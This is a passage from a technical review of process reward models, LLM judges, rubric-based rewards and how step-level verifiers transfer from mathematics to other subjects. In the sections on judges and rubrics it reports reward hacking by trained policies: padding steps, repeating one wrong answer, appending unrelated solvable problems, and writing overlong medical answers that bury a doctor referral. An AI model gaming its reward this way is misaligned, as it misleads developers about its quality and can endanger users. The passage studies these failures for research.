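Rahman's team tested this method only on mathematics, where they could measure how well it worked. On ProcessBench, the PRM in ScalePRM scored 67.5 when its training labels came from voting over 16 checks per solution, compared with 63.9 for single checks and 66.4 when the checker could see the correct answer. The last comparison may favour voting, since the version with answers appears to have used only one check per solution. Rahman's team argue that seeing the answer leads the checker to accept bad steps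 before a right answer and reject good steps before a wrong one. In VersaPRM, however, a judge did far worse without the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps.

In reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter policy reached 47.4% on six benchmarks when a PRM that explains its labels rewarded it based on a final verdict on each whole solution, compared with 43.9% when rewards came from the answer key. Adding the share of correct steps to the reward led the policy to split simple sums into extra steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Using the step labels only where they agreed with the verdict worked best, with 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone.

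Majority voting over 16 checks raised agreement with the team's hand labels on 788 steps to 89%, from 76% for single checks. If the checks had made independent mistakes, agreement should have reached about 98%. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the hand labels, but much of it probably comes from the checks repeating the same mistakes, since one model wrote them all.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

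*effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)*

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), errors become more alike as models become more capable. If all the judges learned from the same old Python textbooks, they may all accept the `print` line without brackets.

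Agreement is even riskier as a direct reward. Rahman and colleagues rewarded answers that matched the most common answer among 16 attempts. Training initially worked as well as it did with the answer key, but it collapsed after 150 updates because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Rubrics that models write for themselves

A rubric breaks a vague judgement into smaller questions, but somebody has to write it. In *Compute as Teacher*, first released in September 2025, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) have the model do so. The policy answers a question eight times, and a frozen copy of the original model merges the answers into one reference answer. The copy then turns the reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against them:

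*reward = criteria met ÷ number of criteria*

An answer about mild high blood pressure that meets four of five criteria gets 0.8. The rubric grades the whole answer, not its steps.

The table shows scores out of 100 on 500 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a test for which physicians wrote the criteria.

| Training reward | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 39 | 29 |
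| Judge compares the answer with the reference | 39 | 40 | 18 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| The model's own rubrics | 43 | 43 | 38 |

The models' own rubrics did about as well as the physicians', and much better than asking a judge whether the answer matched the reference. But GPT-4o graded both the training answers and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o in particular scores highly.

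A rubric written this way also inherits the mistakes in the reference answer. In one published example, a doctor asks for an admission note about a stroke patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's rubric gives credit for saying that the patient has had no chest pain and no recent falls or head injury, although the doctor mentioned none of this. It therefore rewards an answer for inventing findings, including the absence of falls or head injury, which could matter a great deal for someone on a blood thinner.

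### Verifiers that open the files

Once experts have written a rubric, the remaining problem is to judge correctly whether an agent's work meets it. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, using 24 investment-banking tasks in which agents produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. Two bankers independently judged 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

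The team's verifier, Gandalf, is itself an agent. For each criterion, it decides which files to open and what code to run, but it cannot change the work it is grading. The table compares its error rate with those of three existing verifiers on the banking tasks and on 24 personal tasks such as sending messages and booking events.

| Verifier | What it inspects | Banking errors (%) | Personal task errors (%) |
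|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files and environment, choosing its own checks | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3 | 21.8 |
| AutoRubric | The record of the agent's actions | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, in a fixed sequence of checks | 18.5 | 19.8 |

Gandalf made the fewest errors on both, at about a fifth of Archipelago's cost on the banking tasks. It beat AutoRubric, which never opens a file, by only about two points. Gandalf was good at confirming that a figure matched its source (4.8% errors) and worse at judging visual presentation (16.1%) or tracing values between files (15.4%).

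Gandalf grades finished work rather than individual steps, and Dücker's team haven't tested whether training on its grades produces better agents. A developer could run it after every action, much as DataPRM checks each step of an analysis, but most criteria would remain unmet until late in the task. The banking rubrics are also partly answer keys, since many criteria state the expected value, which a tutoring rubric could rarely do.

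### When the judge defines correctness

If the judge's approval is what makes a step correct, a higher score may show only that the policy has learned to please the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as

*judge's score = true quality + bias + noise*

Averaging over more checks reduces the noise in the score. Training raises the score, and it can do so by exploiting the score's bias, for instance by making answers longer or more flattering. In an extreme case, when Rahman and colleagues left out their formatting rules, the policy learned to attach an unrelated problem that it could solve. Because the math problems had known answers, the team could see that accuracy had fallen almost to zero even though the PRM gave the policy full marks.

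Evidence from medicine, where final answers cannot be checked, concerns whole answers rather than individual steps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics raised a small Qwen model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and withheld from training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor in a long answer.

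The rubric rewarded this behaviour because it added up separate points. A reminder to drink water could add as much to the reward as the right decision about urgency, and was much easier to write. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The physicians' score recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's, when the rubric was changed to give credit only for meeting every criterion in a group and to include conditions that cancelled a group's credit.

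A more accurate judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined the rubric criteria that a policy had newly satisfied, according to the judge that trained it. On medical questions, the share of these that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Even with the strong judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models grading without it preferred the original. The answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric largely failed to penalise those two flaws.

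### Checks from outside the loop

One response is to calibrate the judge against human ratings. Shen and colleagues had three people compare the trained model's mathematics solutions with the original model's on 100 problems. The share of solutions that most of the raters found engaging rose from 64% to 87%, so the improvement was real, but it was smaller than the judge's estimate of a rise from 46% to 85%. The raters also had very different standards, and individually rated between 39% and 80% of the original solutions as engaging. Calibrating on a few ratings before training may also be inadequate because the policy may later produce kinds of answers that the raters never saw.

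External sources are more useful for checking facts than for judging teaching decisions. Python's documentation can confirm that `print` needs brackets, but not whether a particular student needs a hint or more time to think.

Another option is to evaluate with a different judge from the one used in training. Yang and colleagues call reusing the same family of judges a circular test. An imperfect second judge can still be useful. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores equally, so it can't make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is therefore a warning that the policy may be exploiting the training judge. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that it isn't, because both judges may share the bias being exploited.

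The strongest check comes from experts whose criteria are not used in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used physicians' criteria in this way to detect the decline, although a model applied them and no clinician graded the answers. Expert time is expensive, and if developers keep choosing training methods by the same experts' scores, they gradually end up optimizing for those scores too.

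The developer of a coding tutor could avoid judges by giving students a new exercise a week later and running tests on their code. That would measure learning more directly than approval does. But it would give only one delayed result for a whole session and wouldn't show which of the tutor's messages had helped.

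## How far reward models trained on mathematics transfer

Without an answer key, step labels take a lot of work to write and are hard to trust. Mathematics already has hundreds of thousands of them, so a PRM trained there would save much of that work if it could also judge steps in chemistry, law or code. Several results above suggest that it often can't. The best mathematical PRM in the MedPRMBench tests missed two-thirds of the clinical errors, and none of the mathematical PRMs in the DataPRM tests matched majority voting at choosing data analyses. But the earliest evidence was encouraging, as is some of the later evidence on code.

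### Fresh exam questions in 2023

Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on exams published after their model's pre-training data was collected, so the model almost certainly hadn't seen the questions. Most came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school students take for university credit, and the AMC, a mathematics competition. Each reward model picked the best of 100 solutions to each question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

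| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, but it beat majority voting by only five questions in chemistry and two in physics. More than half of the questions were mathematics, and school physics and chemistry problems often mainly require calculation. The PRM was also built on GPT-4, which already had a good deal of school science knowledge. Lightman's team concluded only that their PRM still worked after a modest change of material, and the results don't support a stronger conclusion.

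### Gains that fade with distance from mathematics

Zeng and colleagues ran a much broader test for VersaPRM in February 2025. They took up to 150 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a collection of university-level multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each question. They then chose an answer by weighted majority voting, weighting each solution by the lowest score a PRM gave any of its steps.

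The table shows the accuracy of majority voting and how many percentage points each PRM added to it. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was trained only on PRM800K. VersaPRM, the team's own model, was also trained on data from all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +7.46 |
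| Business | 61.34 | +1.68 | +3.16 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +4.30 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +1.47 |

If a PRM gave every solution the same score, weighted voting would turn into ordinary majority voting. A gain close to zero therefore means that the scores said almost nothing about which answer was right. In law, the mathematical PRM's gain amounts to half a question. (The paper's abstract credits it with 1.3 points in law, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to the Math-Shepherd PRM.)

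Weighted voting makes unreliable scores harder to notice, because the votes can outweigh a bad score. When PRMs had to pick a single solution, those trained on mathematics did not beat majority voting in any group of subjects outside mathematics, while VersaPRM beat it in all of them.

### Labelling steps in every subject

To train VersaPRM, Zeng's team took 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions and had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 solutions to each. They removed solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098. They then gave the larger Llama 3.1 70B the correct answers and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps, and had it find the first bad step in each solution.

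A step counted as bad if it was false or irrelevant, led to a dead end, or took too much effort to verify. The judge found a bad step in 47,163 solutions. As in PRM800K, the team treated the steps before the bad one as correct and discarded everything after it.

The team checked the judge on 30 questions, taking one solution it had passed and two it had faulted for each question. They agreed with 70% of its "faulty" verdicts and 83% of its "all correct" ones, which suggests that about three-quarters of the solutions in the dataset have the right label. When the judge worked without the definitions and the answer key, agreement fell only to 62% on the faulty group but to 7% on the other, so it must have found fault with nearly every solution the team considered sound. A cheap judge like this one can extend step labels to law or philosophy only for questions whose answers are already known.

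VersaPRM's largest gain was in law, at 7.9 points, or between 11 and 12 questions. Since its training questions came from the same benchmark as the test, it might have learned only what MMLU-Pro solutions look like. To check, the team trained one PRM on only the mathematics questions in the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. Both training sets had the same format, but the PRM trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so subject variety itself helps.

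Every subject in VersaPRM's test was also in its training data, so the results aren't evidence that it can judge subjects it wasn't trained on. When Shao's team tried VersaPRM on laboratory protocols, it flagged about half of the wrong steps and nearly 14% of the correct ones.

VersaPRM began as a Llama model already trained on the mathematical labels in PRM800K. A version that began as an ordinary Llama model did about as well in other subjects but worse in mathematics. The earlier training thus preserved skill in mathematics but did little for subjects such as law or history. The paper claims a broader benefit, that this training helps a PRM learn from many subjects.

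The team also tried VersaPRM on solutions to law problems from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model that reasons at length before answering. VersaPRM did slightly better than majority voting and the mathematical PRM. DeepSeek-R1 is nearly two years old, and the gain with today's models could be smaller still.

### Mathematical PRMs that choose good code

Code seems to be an exception. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. One learned from mathematics, using steps from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd where several models agreed on the location of the error. The other learned from solutions to programming problems whose steps a language model had labeled.

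Each PRM then chose among eight programs per problem, or four when the policy was QwQ, a model trained to reason at length. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench.

| Policy | One program | Majority voting | Mathematical PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
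| QwQ 32B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematical PRM was ahead in eight of the 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, behind in two and tied in two. Most of the differences are small. On HumanEval+ with the 7B policy, for example, the PRM solved three more problems. The advantage over majority voting also shrank from 4.6 points with the weakest policy to 1.1 with QwQ.

The result may owe as much to a weak code PRM as to a good mathematical one. Some of the mathematical data had human labels and all of it had been filtered for agreement, whereas the code labels came from a model that read the solutions. A PRM trained on labels from running the code, like those that Dai's or Nechnech's team collected, would have been harder to beat.

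Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how a reference model processes the chosen responses. For each of the model's weights, they compute

*activation = | weight × gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight |*

and compare the resulting lists of numbers for two responses. Responses to mathematics and code problems had a similarity of 26.75 before selection and 30.95 after a PRM had chosen among them. The team infers that the PRM favours similar patterns of reasoning in both fields, such as going back to reconsider an earlier step. That would explain why some skill carries over. It would also fit a PRM that rewards the look of careful work, which is often a sign of a correct program but doesn't make it correct.

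### A PRM that writes out its checks

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, got a different result for code. Their PRM, ThinkPRM, writes out its reasoning about every step before giving a verdict. They trained it on 1,000 checks that QwQ wrote for PRM800K solutions, using only checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. These cover about 8,000 step labels, all in mathematics.

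ThinkPRM outperformed a PRM that outputs a score directly on both physics and coding problems. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, but the direct-scoring PRM was trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM led by 8 percentage points, or about seven questions, on 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On 200 LiveCodeBench problems, it led by 4.5 percentage points, or nine problems.

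In physics, the PRMs outperformed the direct scorer when choosing among 32 solutions, because the direct scorer got worse as the number of solutions grew. A larger sample contains more good solutions, but also more bad ones that might receive a high score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing mathematical PRM, also performed poorly on the LiveCodeBench problems, although it was trained on a very large set of step labels.

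Both 14-billion-parameter PRMs started with the same knowledge of physics and programming, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the direct scorer's weakness. Writing out a check seems to help a PRM use its knowledge, and the benefit was greatest on harder questions, but it takes more computation. Khalifa and colleagues also note the drawback that once ThinkPRM marks one step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong too.

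Nobody has shown why direct scoring worked for Chen's team and not for Khalifa's. Chen's PRM was five to ten times as large as the direct scorers in the ThinkPRM tests. It was also built on a general Qwen model, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was built on one specialised in mathematics. The two studies also used different policies and different selections of LiveCodeBench problems. An experiment that changed only the size or only the base model would help explain the difference in results.

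### Missing knowledge and missing logic

Lack of subject knowledge is the obvious reason for a mathematical PRM to fail in law. Suppose a shop advertises a coat for 50 dollars and then refuses to sell it at that price, and a model has to decide whether the shop broke a contract. It reasons as follows:

1. An advertisement is an offer.
2. The customer accepted the offer by asking for the coat.
3. The two therefore had a contract, and the shop broke it.

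Steps 2 and 3 follow from step 1, but step 1 is wrong because courts normally treat an advertisement as an invitation to customers to make an offer. A PRM can't find this mistake by checking whether each step follows from the previous ones.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how common such mistakes are. Human annotators marked and classified the first error in 3,595 solutions by 15 language models. The science questions come from MMLU-Pro, like Zeng's, so the two sets of results can be compared. The last column repeats the gain from Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM.

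| Subject | Calculation errors (%) | Knowledge errors (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 46.5 | 13.0 | +2.00 |
| Physics | 18.4 | 19.6 | +2.94 |
| Biology | 4.7 | 43.5 | +0.31 |
| Computer science | 3.0 | 27.1 | +0.33 |

The mathematical PRM helped in the two subjects where models often miscalculate and hardly at all in the other two. This fits the knowledge explanation, which may also explain why business, which involves much arithmetic, gained more than computer science. Four subjects are too few to prove that explanation, and the two projects used different models to generate solutions.

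Knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The other half of LSR-Ben consists of logic problems, where the question generally supplies all the facts. Four of the five kinds of logic problem had no knowledge errors, and in all five most errors were conclusions that didn't follow. A PRM that had learned to check whether one step follows from another should have done well here, but the 13 PRMs that Sun and colleagues tested were much worse at locating errors in both logic and science than in mathematics.

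Only two of the 13 process reward models (PRMs) were trained on anything other than mathematics. One was VersaPRM, and the other came from *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), which takes its step labels from formal planning problems. The PRMs mostly failed by missing errors, whereas general language models, including Gemini 3, tended to flag too many. The mathematical PRM in the medical tests also missed errors, accepting nearly all of the correct steps but also most of the wrong ones.

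A lower score outside mathematics can also mean only that the questions are harder. *GPRM* (November 2026) reports how often a new 4-billion-parameter PRM preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. It scored 0.71 on MATH, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro, 0.65 on a set of Python exercises and 0.58 on GPQA. Guessing would score about 0.5. Athene-RM-70B, a large general reward model, fell further between MATH and GPQA, from 0.79 to 0.59, so the PRM's drop on GPQA may not reflect poor transfer. On the Python exercises, Athene scored 0.68, close to the PRM's score. These figures concern whole answers, so they don't show whether the PRM can find a bad step.

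### What the base model brings

A PRM gets most of its knowledge from the language model it is trained from. Two of the PRMs that Zeng's team tested were trained on the same labels, PRM800K, but one started from a general Llama model and the other from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The Qwen version gained more in mathematics (4.8 points against 3.0), while the Llama version gained slightly more in other subjects (1.1 against 0.7). Training on all 14 subjects also worked better when it started from the Llama version. The team attributes this to the specialised Qwen model knowing too little about other subjects to benefit fully from the new labels.

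The MedPRMBench experiments show the effect in the opposite direction. Zheng and colleagues trained three models only on medical step labels, then tested them on mathematics.

| Base model | Medical test | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 25.2 |

Qwen3 8B scored 10.8 on ProcessBench before this training. Afterwards it scored nearly as high as the PRM trained on PRM800K, which scored 56.5, even though its training included no mathematical step labels. Some of that rise could have come from learning a sensible threshold for accepting steps, so the team also compared the trained and untrained models on PRMBench, a mathematics test with many kinds of error, with thresholds at which both accepted about 98% of correct steps. The trained model detected 24.7% of the wrong steps and the untrained one about 8%.

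The most likely explanation is that the medical labels taught Qwen3 how to grade steps, and it already knew enough mathematics to apply that skill there. Llama learned the medical task just as well, but far less of what it learned transferred to mathematics, so a good score in the training subject did not predict performance in another.

Zheng's team describe transfer as asymmetric because their medical PRM does well in mathematics but mathematical PRMs do badly in medicine. However, the mathematical PRM in that comparison started from a model specialised in mathematics, while the medical PRM started from a general one. Training Qwen3 8B on mathematical labels and testing it on medicine would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the subject of the labels.

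### Long steps that score too high

PRMs also respond to features of a step that are unrelated to its correctness. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the steps of mathematics solutions without changing their meaning, either by repeating text or by having a model reword it more verbosely. PRMs gave the longer versions higher scores.

One correction for reward models that favor wordy solutions subtracts a length penalty and a second model's estimate of how much the wordy style has raised the score. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose among 16 solutions to each MATH problem, the correction raised accuracy from 45.0% to 49.0% and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 595 tokens to 331. Applied to VersaPRM, it also improved accuracy in several MMLU-Pro subjects, including chemistry, biology and philosophy.

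A preference for long steps could do more harm in an unfamiliar subject, where a PRM has less real evidence for judging them. Legal arguments naturally contain longer sentences than lines of algebra, and their length is a poor guide to their quality. But the bias also lowers accuracy in mathematics, so it can't by itself explain why PRMs do worse elsewhere. These experiments don't compare the size of the bias in mathematics and in law, which would test whether it does more harm in unfamiliar subjects.

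### Choosing answers and training on the scores

The successes with code all come from choosing among finished programs. The SWE-RM experiments showed that a reward model can do this well and still fail in reinforcement learning. When two mathematical PRMs supplied the reward for programming problems retold as stories, they did much worse than a plain check of the final answer. The difference between choosing programs and supplying rewards could explain much of the apparent conflict, although the tasks and PRMs also differed.

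Zeng and colleagues used VersaPRM only to choose answers and guide searches, and they leave open whether it would work as a training reward. They compared it with majority voting, so its gains don't show that labelling separate steps was necessary. An outcome reward model trained on the same subjects might have done as well. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later examined this possibility.

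## A controlled comparison of step and outcome verifiers in fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues first released *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* in October 2025. They reused VersaPRM's training solutions in 14 subjects and trained four kinds of verifier from the same base models.

| Verifier | What it produces | Score for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome classifier | One score, with no explanation | That score |
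| Step classifier | A score for each step, with no explanation | Usually the lowest step score or the product |
| Written outcome verifier | A written check, then "yes" or "no" on whether the answer is correct | Average over ten checks |
| Written step verifier | A written check, then "correct" or "incorrect" for each step | Product of the step probabilities, averaged over ten checks |

VersaPRM is a step classifier. Both written verifiers learned from checks that QwQ-32B wrote, following the recipe that Khalifa and colleagues used for ThinkPRM.

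### Reproducing the result in mathematics

Lee's team began with mathematics, to see whether their set-up reproduced earlier results. They trained all four verifiers on PRM800K. The step classifier was better than the outcome classifier at choosing among 16 solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had found. With the smallest base model (1.5 billion parameters), the outcome classifier did worse than majority voting.

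In this experiment, a solution counted as correct only if people had marked every step correct, whether or not its final answer matched an answer key. The outcome classifier therefore learned from the same human judgements as the step classifier, but without the location of the error. The comparison isolates the effect of including that location, which had some benefit for classifiers.

The verifiers that wrote out a check before scoring beat both classifiers, which is consistent with the findings of Khalifa's team. But even in mathematics, the outcome verifier that wrote out a check did slightly better than the step verifier that did so. Step labels therefore helped in mathematics only when the verifier gave its score without first writing out a check.

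### Results in fourteen subjects

In the main test, five policies answered 2,063 MMLU-Pro questions, and each verifier chose among 16 solutions to each question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with 14-billion-parameter verifiers, averaged over five training runs. For the step classifier, the table uses the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

| Policy | Majority voting | Outcome classifier | Step classifier | Written outcome | Written step |
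|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The step classifier no longer has an advantage. The two classifiers are never more than 0.8 points apart, and the outcome classifier is slightly ahead on average. The written outcome verifier is best for every policy, beating the next best by two to five points. The five-point lead, with Llama 3.1 8B, is about 100 questions, so this evidence is much firmer than most of the comparisons on code and agents, where a few tasks often decided the result.

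Lee and colleagues' description of the written step verifier as the worst of the four holds when there are few solutions to choose from. With four solutions per question, it came last for all five policies, averaging 60.9%, compared with 62.1% for the step classifier, 62.5% for the outcome classifier and 64.2% for the written outcome verifier. With 16 solutions, it came last for only three policies, and its average of 65.5% was level with the two classifiers. It still trailed the written outcome verifier by almost four points, although both wrote out their checks.

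The written outcome verifier also led with two smaller base models. One of them, Qwen3 8B, had not learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Changing the training settings of the two step verifiers raised their scores by at most half a point.

The team then tested the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro on three other benchmarks. The written outcome verifier again did best on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. On MedQA and on LEXam, a set of law exam questions, both written verifiers clearly beat both classifiers. The written outcome verifier beat the written step verifier on SmolLM3's solutions and did about as well as it on Gemma's.

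Those medical and legal results cover only two policies. Lee's team left out the other three because they did worse than random guessing. That is odd for MedQA, where a Qwen model of the same size answered 61% of questions correctly in the Med-TIV tests, so the problem was probably in the prompts or answer format.

Written checks also reduced the need for training data in each subject. When the team trained a separate verifier for each of the 14 subjects, both classifiers did much worse than when trained on all subjects together, and the outcome classifier declined slightly more. The written verifiers lost little and sometimes improved. However, the written outcome verifier needed more computation, taking 0.057 seconds per solution, roughly a hundred times as long as the classifiers, which took about 0.0005 seconds.

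### Solutions that correct themselves

Lee and colleagues give several reasons why step verifiers are weak. One is that they can't properly score a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it. Suppose a model solving Mia's problem writes that the pens and notebooks cost 24 dollars, then adds "wait, 12 + 10 is 22" and answers 28. A step classifier might score the five steps 0.98, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.97. The lowest score is 0.10, so the solution would rank below almost any other, even though its answer is right.

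The labels make this worse because they contain no example of a successful correction. VersaPRM's judge was told that a good step can correct an earlier mistake, but had to report only the first bad step. The written step verifier was trained on checks that stopped at the first error, and it usually stops before reaching the correction.

To measure the effect, the team tested the verifiers on the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, which make up 15.3% of the collection. Both step verifiers did particularly badly on them. Increasing the base model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the outcome verifiers but made the step verifiers worse, perhaps because the larger models had learned the first-error rule more thoroughly.

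This test has two weaknesses. Every solution in it has a right answer, so a verifier that approved everything would get a perfect score. And ProcessBench marks only the earliest error, so it doesn't show whether the solution later corrected it. In some of these solutions the model will have corrected its mistake, but in others a false step happened not to affect the answer. A PRM is meant to reject the second kind, such as the MedPRMBench solution with the invented blood test.

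The team checked whether the outcome verifiers were only recognising familiar answers. They kept the last step of each solution and replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The outcome verifiers' scores fell sharply, and fell further with the larger base model. So outcome verifiers use the reasoning rather than just approving any solution with the right answer. But a verifier could detect unrelated steps without being able to find one subtle error in an otherwise sound argument.

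### Errors that grow with length

A step verifier judges every step, so a longer solution gives it more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent. A sound five-step solution then passes every check 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a sound 20-step solution does so 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. They measure a verifier's error on a logarithmic scale:

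*log error = log (verifier's probability that the solution is right ÷ true probability)*

If the verifier multiplies its step scores, the log error of the solution is the sum of the log errors of its steps. For a solution with T steps, the theorem for the step classifier is

*average squared log error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T*

σ² is a lower bound on the variance of the error per step, averaged over the solution. Errors more than k steps apart must be uncorrelated, and ρ limits how much errors within k steps of each other can cancel out. The result is useful only if σ² is larger than 2kρ. For the written step verifier, the lower bound rises to σ² + τ², where τ² is the variance added by sampling a written check.

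If the errors are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 0.04 for four steps and 0.25 for 25 steps. Taking square roots gives typical log errors of at least 0.2 and 0.5, so the estimated probability is off by a factor of about 1.2 for the short solution and 1.6 for the long one.

For both outcome verifiers, the corresponding theorem gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on T:

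*average squared log error ≤ maximum variance + average squared bias*

The contrast between the theorems is weaker than it looks, because the team assumes that the variance of an outcome verifier's error has a maximum that doesn't depend on length, which is most of what the theorem about outcome verifiers concludes. Like a step verifier, an outcome verifier has to follow the argument, and it may well get worse at this as the argument gets longer. The proofs also assume that a correct final step means all earlier steps were correct, which rules out the self-correcting solutions in the team's other explanation.

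The experiments give some support for this. The team grouped MMLU-Pro solutions by length, from one or two steps in the shortest group to between 14 and 162 in the longest, and had each verifier accept those it scored above 0.5. As the solutions got longer, both step verifiers fell well behind the outcome verifiers. A fixed cutoff penalizes long solutions, though. Twenty steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of 0.36, which fails the cutoff, but the same solution can still win a best-of-16 selection if the other candidates score lower. When all the candidates are about equally long, the penalty is about the same for each.

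This may be why length mattered less for choosing answers. Across the 14 subjects, the team found a correlation of −0.61 between the average number of steps and the written step verifier's gain over majority voting, but only −0.06 for the step classifier. The correlations for the outcome classifier and the written outcome verifier were 0.32 and 0.40, which could easily be due to chance with so few subjects.

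### Wrong labels

In the mathematics experiment, people labeled the steps, and the outcome labels were derived from those labels. In the 14-subject experiment, the outcome verifiers could learn from the answer key, but the step labels came from Llama 3.1 70B, whose verdicts appear to be wrong for about a quarter of the solutions. The two experiments therefore differ in both subject and step-label quality, and the results can't separate the effects of the two.

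To see how much wrong labels matter, Lee's team flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. They varied the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step's label, then tested the step verifiers on GSM8K. The step classifier was very sensitive to the flips, and the written step verifier was much less so.

This fits badly with the paper's abstract, which attributes the poor results of the written step verifier in particular to label noise. Both may be right, because random flips differ from a judge model's mistakes, which can be systematic. If Llama 70B consistently misunderstands a point of contract law, a verifier trained on its labels will learn the same misunderstanding, and a written verifier can then support it with a convincing explanation. The team didn't test this kind of noise.

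In a test of better labels, Gemini 2.0 Flash relabelled the training steps, replacing about 60% of the labels. With Llama 3.1 8B's solutions, this raised the step classifier's score from 65.6% to 66.6%, while the outcome classifier in the same table scored 65.4%. The written step verifier rose by 0.6 points, to 64.8%.

Cleaner labels may restore the step classifier's small lead over the outcome classifier. The evidence is weak, because the unchanged step classifier scored 64.9% in another of the paper's tables, and the one-point gain isn't much larger than the difference between its scores in the two tables. The written outcome verifier was still well ahead, at 70.0%. An experiment with human step labels in law or biology would be more informative, but expensive.

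### Filtering that removes long solutions

The written verifiers learn only from checks that agree with the labels. A check has to match one label for the outcome verifier and every step's label for the step verifier, which is harder when the solution is long. If a check had an independent 90% chance of matching each step's label, it would be kept 73% of the time for a three-step solution and 21% of the time for a 15-step solution.

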